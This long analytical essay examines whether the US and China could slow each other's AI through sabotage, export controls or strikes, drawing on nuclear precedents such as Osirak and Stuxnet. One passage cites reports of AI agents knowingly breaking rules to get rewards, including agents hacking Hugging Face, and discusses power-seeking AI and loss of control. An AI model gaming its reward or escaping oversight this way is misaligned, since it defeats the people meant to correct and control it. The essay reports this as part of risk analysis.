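B also can't choose the length of a delay very precisely. If A is four months ahead and B tries to delay it by exactly that much, but is as likely to do too much as too little, B has an even chance of ending up ahead. Delaney counts Chinese attacks as effective only if they delay American AI by at least six months. If the United States were four months ahead, a delay that long would let China overtake it, unless China slowed down as well. He thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If China attacked while racing ahead with its own AI, he expects the United States to escalate.

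### A lasting drag

A restriction on inputs can slow a state for years. If B can progress at only 70 per cent of A's pace, it falls another 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months behind each year. A four-month lag grows to 7.6 months after one year and 14.8 months after three. The lag reaches 12 months, the bottom of the range Anthropic wants, after a little over two years. The extra months would matter even more if AI progress were accelerating.

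A single attack cannot permanently close the gap if B progresses more slowly than A. Suppose A has a four-month lead, and B progresses at 70 per cent of A's pace because A has more chips. If B stops A's work completely for six months, the two will be almost level when A resumes. But A will regain its four-month lead 20 months after the attack began, and B will have to attack again.

American chip controls are meant to have this sort of lasting effect. They stop Chinese companies from hiring foreign manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make advanced AI chips. CFR explains that these companies therefore depend on Chinese factories, which are much less advanced and can make far fewer chips. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's best chip performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100.

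Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them or finding better methods, so a chip that is 60 per cent as good does not make a country's AI progress 60 per cent as fast. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls depend on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. It predicts that they will largely fail, and that smuggling will be only one of the reasons.

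The size of the American lead gives this argument some support. If the controls had held China to 70 per cent of the American pace since October 2022, they would have added nearly 13 months to the gap by May 2026. Anthropic put the whole lead at that time at "several months or more". The lead is hard to measure, and Anthropic might reply that closing the loopholes it complains about would slow China more. But the controls as Washington has applied them do not seem to have come close to holding China to 70 per cent of the American pace.

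A government can adjust a drag more easily than an attack, since it can relax a licensing rule but cannot quickly restore a destroyed data centre. A gradual change also leaves more time to bargain, which in Powell's model makes war less likely. But the government has to lift the drag in time. If B held A to 70 per cent of B's own pace, B would catch up after just over 13 months, and from then on the same policy would leave A further and further behind.

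### Two nations that build and degrade

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) maps a rivalry in which each side builds up its own AI and holds back the other's. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. Their model is a *causal loop diagram*, a chart of which quantities raise or lower others.

Clancy and Naugle begin with one nation. As its AI grows, the nation runs short of an input such as chips, electricity or skilled workers. The shortage prompts it to invest, but new capacity takes time to arrive, and some inputs take much longer than others. If the capacity comes soon enough, growth continues until the next shortage. Otherwise growth stalls. Clancy and Naugle expect a nation's AI to grow quickly at first and then level off as it reaches the limits of its resources, though foreign supplies may let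 it grow for longer.

Clancy and Naugle then add a rival with the same structure. Each nation can raise the limits on its own growth and degrade the other's resources. They think an arms race could follow if leaders start to base their decisions on the rival's relative power. A nation might then try to hold its rival back even if its own AI was growing well.

These loops include no point at which either nation would stop. If A builds more, B becomes relatively weaker and has more reason to build and to degrade A's resources. A then has the same reasons to respond. However, the model is only qualitative, and Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned it into a simulation, so it cannot show how strong these reactions would be or whether the damage on each side would cancel out.

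A follower with far fewer chips could fall further behind in an exchange of attacks, even if it did as much damage as it suffered. If the leader has 1,000 units of computing power and the follower has 100, and each destroys 50 of the other's, the leader's advantage rises from 10:1 to 19:1. To keep the original ratio, the leader would have to lose ten units for every unit the follower lost.

### Reciprocal slowdown

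Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that mutual deterrence is different from a race. They define a racing state as one that acts mainly to speed up its own AI development and reach AGI first. It avoids anything that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. Under MAIM, each state still tries to slow the other, but each also slows its own AI development because of the other's threats, which they call a "reciprocal slow down".

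This holds if both sides can carry out their threats. If B can sabotage A but A cannot respond, only A has to slow down. B would then be acting as a racing state does, whatever it said about stability. A would have good reason to ask B to limit its own AI before believing that B wanted to limit everyone's.

A mutual slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But *Against racing to AGI* considers the possibility that states in a long standoff will want AI that can prevail over a powerful adversary, and will therefore be encouraged to build systems that seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and leave open whether deterrence would make a loss of control more or less likely.

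### Does only the gap matter?

Delaney writes that "the gap in capabilities is what counts". In his view, there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence, so the United States would not automatically dominate China by getting there a week earlier.

This is a convincing account of domination, as long as A can't do anything irreversible during its week alone. It does not work for loss of control, because catching up with A would not protect B from an AI that nobody controls. Delaney acknowledges that an American superintelligence that disempowered both countries would be no better for China than American dominance.

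Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards they have learned to pursue, including reports of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such behaviour is far from a superintelligence escaping human control, but it suggests that control problems can begin at much lower levels of capability.

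The danger of a given level of AI capability depends on how much developers know about safety. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a toy model from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, in which developers can use AI safely only if its capability stays below the top of a "safety range". Progress in safety research raises this limit. For example, if capability starts at 8 and rises by 2 a year, while the limit starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year, capability will reach the limit after two years, when both are at 12.

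If mutual sabotage stopped all progress in capability for six months while safety research continued, capability would catch up with safety research after three years instead of two. The six-month halt would cause a one-year delay because safety research would move further ahead during it. If the attacks also stopped safety research for those six months, the delay would be only six months. None of these figures depends on the gap between A and B.

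But the gap can affect how careful the two sides are. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are closely matched. One example is the winner-takes-all race described earlier, with fairly low uncertainty, where losing control is five times as bad for each state as a safe win is good. Their formulas imply that both states will pause if one has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike. If the two are evenly matched, they may both pause or both race.

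A small gap has the opposite effect in the cases called Subversion, where losing control would do less harm and a follower that is far behind races while the leader pauses. So if B narrows the gap to protect itself from domination, it could make a loss of control either more or less likely, depending on how seriously both governments take the danger.

Of the four aims, only a ceiling on everyone deals directly with both dangers. It would keep AI at levels that people could control and narrow the gap, because A would have to wait at the ceiling while B caught up. A could still have more chips and run more copies of its AI, so B might want limits on those too. A ceiling on the rival alone would leave a state exposed to its own mistakes. A lasting lead would reduce the danger of losing control only if the leader used some of its extra time to be careful.

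### Knowing when to stop

A state that wants a ceiling on a rival's AI would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power and find smaller and smaller projects, because algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues base one of their main calculations on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, reaching the same level would take a third as much computing power after one year and 1/27 as much after three. This is a good reason to restrict research as well, as Scher and colleagues propose, though research is much harder to see than a data centre.

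Moolenaar's rule for a lasting lead has a clear stopping point, but to apply it, officials would have to know how much computing power China has. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of computing power and China has 50 units of imported chips, plus either 20 or 80 units of its own. The American advantage would be about 14 to 1 in the first case, where the rule would allow exports, and about 8 to 1 in the second, where it would forbid them.

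Mistakes would last because chips work for several years. AI Frontiers suggests that officials decide which error would be worse, selling too many chips or needlessly hurting American companies, and set the ratio accordingly. This is sensible, but someone who fears China's progress will always have a reason to demand a larger margin. And if Chatham House is right about hardware, officials could misjudge China's AI even if they counted every chip correctly.

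The same problem affects a state that only wants to keep the gap small. Suppose A and B can each accept being two months behind, but their estimates of the gap may be wrong by up to three months in either direction. If they appear level, B could really be three months behind. B can be sure it is safe only if it appears to be at least one month ahead. The same is true of A, and since they can't both appear to be ahead, they can't both be sure they are safe.

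In general, both sides can be sure they are safe only if the possible error in their estimate is no larger than the lag each can accept. This assumes they share the same estimate, which Rendall and colleagues think is unlikely.

If the error is too large, further sabotage cannot satisfy both sides, but better information might. Barnett and Scher think states could get better at both monitoring and sabotaging each other's projects. These improvements may work against each other, because A has more reason to hide its AI if B gets better at attacking it. After an attack, B might know less about A's progress than it did before.

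## What past attempts to hold back a rival's technology achieved

States have attacked each other's nuclear programmes since 1942, and the United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since 2022. To estimate how much any of these efforts delayed a rival, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which usually involves some guesswork.

### The strike on China that never happened

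In the early 1960s President Kennedy looked for a way to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson use declassified documents to show that his administration sent spy planes and satellites over China, sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, and discussed sabotage with the government of Taiwan. One official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "kind of an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

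Nobody had yet worked out in detail what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in April 1964, after Kennedy's death. He considered four methods:

- An American air raid would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not manage a raid alone, and the United States could not hide its help.
- The United States had no suitable agents inside China to attack on the ground.
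- A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by air, could do great damage but not destroy a facility completely.

Johnson thought that even a successful attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China was determined to have a bomb, so it would probably rebuild underground and strengthen its air defences.

We can't check this estimate because the attack never took place, but the planners had poor intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had. Johnson believed that the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou might never be finished, though it had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. If saboteurs had attacked only the fuel plant at Baotou, which Johnson thought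 they could perhaps destroy, Lanzhou might have kept producing bomb-grade uranium.

President Lyndon Johnson decided against an attack because China might have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases, the Soviet Union refused to help, and an election was approaching. He also had less to gain than Kennedy had supposed. Robert Johnson had argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, and one White House official concluded that this weakened the case for attacking.

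The documents published by the National Security Archive (2001) include a dissent by George Rathjens, an arms control official. He thought that even a small Chinese arsenal could be very dangerous, and that destroying China's facilities would help stop other countries from seeking the bomb. He may have been right about the second point, since India tested a nuclear device ten years later. But China did not become the aggressor Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good.

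Some American officials underestimated how soon China would test a bomb, then overestimated its progress with missiles. In 1965 naval intelligence expected China to have missile submarines within a few years, and navy officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

### Osirak

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Many American officials later believed the raid had saved the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Dick Cheney, then the defense secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots.

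*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources that became available later, suggests that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq ran the new programme very inefficiently, but within ten years it was almost able to build a bomb. The 1991 war then interrupted the work.

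The raid made an Iraqi bomb harder to build but also made Iraq more determined to build one, so it makes little sense to describe its effect as a delay of some number of years. Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and a working reactor might then have sped up its progress. If so, the raid did gain Israel some time. But if Iraq would have been content with a civilian reactor, the raid helped to bring about the weapons programme it was meant to prevent.

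In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state that has just begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find foreign suppliers. A state partway there will face higher costs but also have a new reason to want a deterrent. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, has powerful groups at home with an interest in doing so, and may even speed up its work in response to an attack.

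She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, since there are too few cases to test it properly. If it also holds for AI, it weakens the case for trying to stop the United States or China by force, because both already know how to build advanced models and have large industries that depend on them.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are believed to have built, destroyed nearly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, about a fifth of those in operation. American officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years.

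Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Natanz and reported regularly on its centrifuges, so outsiders have unusually good evidence about the Stuxnet attack, though they still disagree about what it achieved. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, argued that the inspectors' data implied far more damage than Iran admitted. Iran also shut down many of its centrifuges for months, probably to limit the damage. But according to a passage quoted in the Iran Times, the institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

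Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more sceptical, considering the evidence of damage circumstantial. She thinks the worm may have helped Iran overall. One reason, summarised in Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran might not otherwise have found. Iran had more centrifuges after the worm's discovery than before.

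Critics also point out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. This growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but it is weak evidence about whether Stuxnet delayed it. Iran added an average of about 1,500 kilograms a year. If losing a fifth of its centrifuges had cut production by a fifth for a whole year, Iran would have produced about 300 kilograms less, which is under 4 per cent of its 2013 stock. A shortfall of that size could easily go unnoticed in such rapid growth.

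The estimates range from a two-year delay to a small benefit for Iran, even though inspectors were counting the machines. The effects of sabotage against AI would be even harder to measure, because no inspectors publish regular counts of the chips in American and Chinese data centres, let alone of the discoveries in their laboratories.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

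Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many of these attacks. The table gives the results of some less famous than the one on Osirak.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44 | A commando raid failed. Bombing in 1943 set production back by a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry that was taking the heavy water to Germany. |
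| Iranian nuclear power plant at Bushehr, from 1984 | Iraq attacked the unfinished plant several times, with varying damage. |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | American bombing heavily damaged some plants, but many bombs missed and some sites escaped because the United States did not know about them. |
| Iraqi enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, 1993 | American cruise missiles significantly reduced one of Iraq's enrichment efforts. |
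| Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel heavily damaged the reactor before it started working, and Syria bulldozed the remains. |

The Syrian case is the clearest success. Syria had a single site, built with North Korean help, and is not known to have tried again. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) notes that both peacetime strikes it found, Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria, were against programmes concentrated in one place. Such a programme may also depend on foreign suppliers, who can refuse to replace what it has lost. France stopped helping Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid.

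All the successful attacks also came well before the target was close to having a bomb. *Attacking the Atom* presents this as a paradox, because an attack at that stage is the hardest to justify under international law. If a government waits for better evidence, it can defend its decision more easily, but its attack is less likely to achieve anything.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied why states attack, and found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation prevented attacks when a state felt threatened enough. But almost none of the states attacked had nuclear weapons. The one exception Fuhrmann describes is Israel, and the missiles Iraq fired at its Dimona plant in 1991 landed far from it. In 1969 the Soviet Union seriously considered striking nuclear facilities in China, which already had nuclear weapons, but did not.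 These cases therefore provide very little evidence about how the United States or China would respond to an attack on its own territory.

### The strikes on Iran

Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to be a much harder target than Iraq or Syria because its programme was spread over several sites, it might have had secret ones, and it had enough experts to rebuild quickly. They also thought an attack was unlikely, because Iran had never fought a direct war against Israel or the United States. Both countries attacked Iran in June 2025, so patterns from a handful of earlier cases may not be a reliable guide to what states will do.

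President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. Reuters noted at the time that many experts expect such attacks to delay a determined country's nuclear programme without ending it. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. These estimates depend on assumptions about what equipment and enriched uranium survived, and on whether Iran would rebuild.

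In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, this time hitting Iran's military and senior leaders. Evidently neither government thought the first attack had removed the danger from Iran. The second attack started a wider war, which makes it even harder to isolate the attacks' effect on the nuclear programme. War could leave Iran with less money and fewer experts, but it could also convince whoever governs Iran that the country needs a bomb.

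### What the chip controls have done

The American chip controls are the closest precedent for holding back a rival's AI. They have targeted AI, in peacetime, for more than four years, but the policy has been inconsistent. The first rules, in October 2022, allowed Nvidia to design a slightly weaker chip, the H800, for Chinese customers. Washington banned the H800 a year later, but by then Chinese companies had had time to buy it in large numbers. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model that R1 was based on. The government later licensed sales of the stronger H200, and closed part of the loophole for renting chips only in November 2026.

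The controls have almost certainly left China with fewer good chips. Chinese companies have smuggled Nvidia's products and rented them abroad, which they would not have needed to do if they could have bought as many as they wanted. Huawei has not filled the gap. Estimates of its production vary widely, but the forecast that Anthropic cites would have to be very wrong for China to be self-sufficient.

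The effect on China's AI models is much less clear. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Anthropic's rougher estimate in May is consistent with this.

We can't tell what the controls achieved from a lag of seven months alone, because we don't know how far behind China would have been without them. If China would have been level with the United States, the controls account for the whole lag. But China might have been seven months behind anyway, because American companies began earlier, spent more and attracted many of the best researchers. In that case, the controls had no effect on the lag. The controls might even have reduced the lag, if the shortage pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

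Changes over time don't settle the question either. The controls were in force throughout the period Epoch studied, yet the lag varied by as much as ten months, so other things must have affected it too, including the release dates of individual models, how much American companies revealed, and how much each side was investing. The controls also changed during that time, and chips that companies bought or smuggled before a new rule remained useful for years. A rule could therefore take a long time to have its full effect.

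Copying makes the lag an especially poor measure of the controls' effect. If Chinese developers can reproduce an American advance several months after its release, they will stay several months behind whether they have many chips or only just enough. The shortage might instead limit how many people can use a Chinese model or how many experiments a laboratory can run. These limits matter for national power, and would matter more if AI systems began to do most AI research, since China could then run fewer of those systems. The controls could therefore widen the gap in what the two countries can do with their best models without widening the gap between the models themselves.

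To separate these effects, we would need to compare China with a similar country that faced no controls, and there isn't one. The best evidence is probably what Chinese developers say about their problems and how hard they work to get foreign chips. This suggests that the controls do hinder them, but it doesn't show how many months the controls have added to the lag. As for absolute suppression, the controls have clearly not kept Chinese AI below any particular level, since the best Chinese models of 2026 are far better than the best American models of 2022.

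### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The Modern War Institute reports that the strikes disrupted services to banks, payment platforms and other customers. An attack a month later damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Neither account gives the length of the outages.

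Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack in February. According to the Modern War Institute, Iran aimed to punish American companies and the organisations that relied on them, and to threaten worse if it did not get what it wanted. Iran then named 18 large technology companies as legitimate targets. In deterrence terms, this was punishment, and nothing suggests that Iran wanted to stop anyone from training a more advanced model. We therefore cannot use the time Amazon's customers waited for their services to estimate how long a similar attack would delay an AI project.

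The attacks show that a state will bomb commercial data centres, at least in a war and on the territory of countries without nuclear weapons, and that a fairly weak military can reach such large, fixed targets. But most American and Chinese data centres are inside the two countries' own borders. The Modern War Institute points out that this gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attackers.

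### Could the United States and China deny AI to each other?

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could disable a rival's AI project, while Mazarr thinks the superpowers have too many AI sites for either to destroy the other's without nuclear weapons. The nuclear record mostly supports Mazarr. Attempts to stop nuclear programmes succeeded most clearly against small ones with a single important site and a foreign supplier. American and Chinese AI companies, by contrast, work at many sites, make money from their products, and employ thousands of people who would still know how to train a model after an attack.

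AI companies also add chips very quickly. Suppose A's stock of chips starts at 1 and would normally grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock has. The table compares an attack that destroys 90 per cent of A's existing chips, one that cuts A's supply of new chips by 90 per cent, and both together.

| What happens | A's chips after one year | After two years | How far behind schedule after two years |
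|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.3 | 10.9 | – |
| A loses 90 per cent of its existing chips | 2.4 | 10.0 | 1 month |
| A loses 90 per cent of its new chips | 1.2 | 2.0 | 17 months |
| A loses both | 0.3 | 1.1 | 23 months |

If B destroys nearly all of A's chips but leaves the supply of new ones alone, A will have as many as before in about six and a half months. After two years it will be only a month behind schedule, because it will have bought most of its chips after the attack. A will also have lost the work the destroyed chips would have done, so measured by all the computing A does over the two years, the attack sets it back about two months.

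This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same pace and can find buildings and electricity for them. The delay would be longer if investors refused to fund data centres that an enemy could bomb. But A's government might take over the investment, and it could also move the surviving chips to the most important work. If A's leading developer had been using 20 per cent of the country's AI chips, and an attack destroyed 80 per cent of the total, A could give the developer all the remaining chips. The developer would then have as many as before, while other AI users in the country would have none.

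Cutting off new chips does far more harm, because many of the chips A will need do not exist yet. Chip factories are also the closest thing in AI to the Norwegian heavy-water plant, because very few can make the best chips and nobody could replace them quickly. But most of these factories are in Taiwan, so attacking them would mean attacking a third party, which could start a much larger war. It would also hurt the attacker, since both American and Chinese developers use chips made there.

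The United States can restrict China's supply without bombing anything, whereas China's raw materials give it weaker leverage. This is a problem for the argument that a trailing state will stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage, because the leader currently has the better means of denial even though the trailing state has more reason to use them.

None of this would keep a determined superpower's AI below a fixed level indefinitely. Even the worst case in the table leaves A about two years behind schedule, with its researchers still finding ways to do more with each chip. Experts on nuclear weapons would call that a modest delay, and in their field it often is, because a bomb is just as dangerous two years later. But in AI, two years is more than three times Epoch's average for the lag between China and the United States. An attack that couldn't cap the victim's AI could therefore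 still set it back a great deal relative to the attacker's, if the attacker's AI kept improving and the victim did not reply in kind.

Timing is a problem for either aim. Cutting off new chips is much less useful once the rival has the ones it needs running. But a state would probably get its strongest evidence of a dangerous project only from systems already running. Nuclear programmes posed a similar problem, because they were easiest to stop early, when the threat was hardest to prove.

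## Would states act in time, and would the target give way?

Suppose B is prepared to attack A's AI project if A comes close to a decisive strategic advantage. B still has to notice the danger early enough, decide that A has gone too far, and accept the risk of fighting a nuclear power. Even then, the attack achieves little unless A slows down instead of rebuilding behind better defences or hitting back.

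### Noticing the danger

B can count A's data centres from space but has trouble seeing what happens inside them. Jason Ross Arnold raised this problem in his AI Frontiers essay on observability. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he also warns that a sudden jump in A's capabilities could catch B off guard.

Some invented numbers show how much trouble poor information can cause. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that A is close to a decisive advantage. B's intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if this were true, and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. If they do raise the alarm, the chance that A really is close is

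(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32,

so the alarm is false about two times in three. B might attack anyway. In the worked example based on Fearon's model, B attacks once it puts the chance of total eclipse above about 26 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame such mistakes on the race rather than on MAIM, and reply that inspections and regular talks would make the mistakes less likely. This is a fair defence of the policy they recommend, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work before the inspections exist, when B would have to rely on its spies.

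Delaney thinks China's spies would follow technical progress fairly well, because American companies' security is probably too weak to stop them. China may miss its chance to act if progress is very fast, but if it is very slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Delaney thinks a danger that developed over months or years would probably leave China time to respond.

However, China could know what American developers are doing and still misjudge where it will lead. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be concentrating on other kinds of AI when the United States succeeds. Better espionage would not correct this mistake, because leaders could receive accurate reports and still think them unimportant.

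David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the critique *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks B might have no time to respond. He argues that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, so B could not use the start of one as its signal to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take much longer, but add that if it proved too fast, states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit with a wider safety margin.

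An earlier limit would give B more time, but it would also cover more ordinary work. Suppose B threatened to attack any company whose AI led half of its AI research. Anthropic, which says Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August 2026, would already be about halfway to that limit. A would have less to gain by complying, and B would have more opportunities to mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance.

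### Deciding where the line is

Unlike a nuclear launch, AI progress has no obvious moment at which it becomes intolerable. Delaney thinks the United States could exploit this with "salami-slicing" tactics, adding a little computing power at a time and making each training run slightly larger, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Even recursive self-improvement could begin gradually.

In the earlier game about restraint, B loses 20 if A tramples it and 4 if B attacks. If each step A takes adds two percentage points to the chance of trampling, a single step adds only 0.4 to B's expected loss, far less than the 4 it would lose by attacking. But after ten steps the total risk is 20 per cent and B's expected loss from waiting is also 4, so attacking is as good as waiting. B can therefore resist salami-slicing if it judges the total risk and not just the latest step. Its leaders would still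 have to explain to their own public and to other governments why they went to war over the eleventh step and not the tenth.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has specified exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

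Ambiguity can deter more than a clear line does. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an opponent can safely go right up to a line it knows. Suppose A can take ten steps towards superintelligence, each worth 1 to A, and would lose 6.5 if B attacked. If B announces that it will attack at the sixth step, A takes five. If A knows only that B will attack at one of the ten steps, each equally likely, the first step carries a 10 per cent risk. If B has not attacked by the fifth step, that step carries a one in six risk. A's expected loss from taking it is about 1.08, which is more than the step is worth, so A stops after four.

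This works only if A believes that B will attack at some point. If A thinks there is an even chance that B is bluffing, the risk that the next step will trigger an attack never rises above about 9 per cent, and A takes all ten steps. Delaney thinks the United States might make this mistake about China, which has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. China could use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to show that it was serious.

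The comparison with cyberattacks on infrastructure also has a weakness. A state gains little from blacking out a rival's cities in peacetime, so even a vague threat may deter it. A's companies, however, make money from each improvement in their AI and would want to keep improving it even if their government had no interest in dominating anyone. B would therefore need a more believable threat, and probably a clearer one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations. They want states to start with a rough limit, such as a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, and clarify it through continuing talks.

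### Would B decide to attack?

Two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into preventive war. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables they use:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
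- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

The last of these matters because B has less reason to avoid a war if it thinks it will have to fight one anyway.

Burdette and Demelash apply these variables to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. But they think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

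This finding suggests that the leader may be the more likely attacker, although MAIM's supporters mostly worry about an attack by the trailing state. That is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may be able to use it against a rival that has nothing comparable. A trailing state would have to attack a stronger opponent over something that might never exist. Stokes's proposed exercise on keeping China from developing AGI shows that at least some people in Washington are thinking about how a leader might intervene.

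However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the American atomic monopoly, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China already has nuclear weapons, so an American attack on China to preserve an AGI monopoly would be much more dangerous. If Burdette and Demelash are right, B's most dangerous moment may come when it is about to catch up.

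Leaders' expectations could matter as much as the technology. According to the passage quoted in Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Import AI describes a dilemma, because telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might make them more likely to attack. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI if its rival is already nervous. He admits that the US government would struggle to lower expectations, since AI companies have good commercial reasons to raise them.

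Keeping leaders ignorant would not be safe either. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have direct experience of it. This would make a preventive war less likely, but governments would also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. It might be unable to eliminate a rival's AI programme, and cyberattacks might not be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again to avoid a rival's decisive advantage. An attack would be especially likely if the rival's best AIs were clearly going through an intelligence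 explosion. B would need unusually good intelligence to know this in time.

B may also have better options than attacking. Mueller and Delaney both suggest that China could let American companies lead and then copy their work. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might expect to be better at putting AGI to use, or might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, an attack would be counterproductive because it would interrupt the research China hoped to copy.

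Even if China expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage, it might not expect the United States to use it. Delaney distinguishes such an advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let its holder get its way while sacrificing almost nothing. A dominant United States might still leave China alone because a confrontation would use up resources and disrupt trade. Chinese leaders could hardly rely on this, though, since the United States might later decide that a confrontation was worth it.

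States would be much less reluctant to attack a rival's AI if they were already at war over something else. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, partly because Taiwan produces so many of the world's advanced chips. Delaney adds that attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, whatever it believed about superintelligence. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf during a war that had begun over other issues.

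### Is the wait for AGI the most dangerous time?

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same volume, argues that a long wait is dangerous because of a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself alarm another state that cannot tell whether they are defensive. She thinks this deep uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin and Cuba. Mutual ignorance about AI could similarly convince a state that it should strike before its rival grew stronger.

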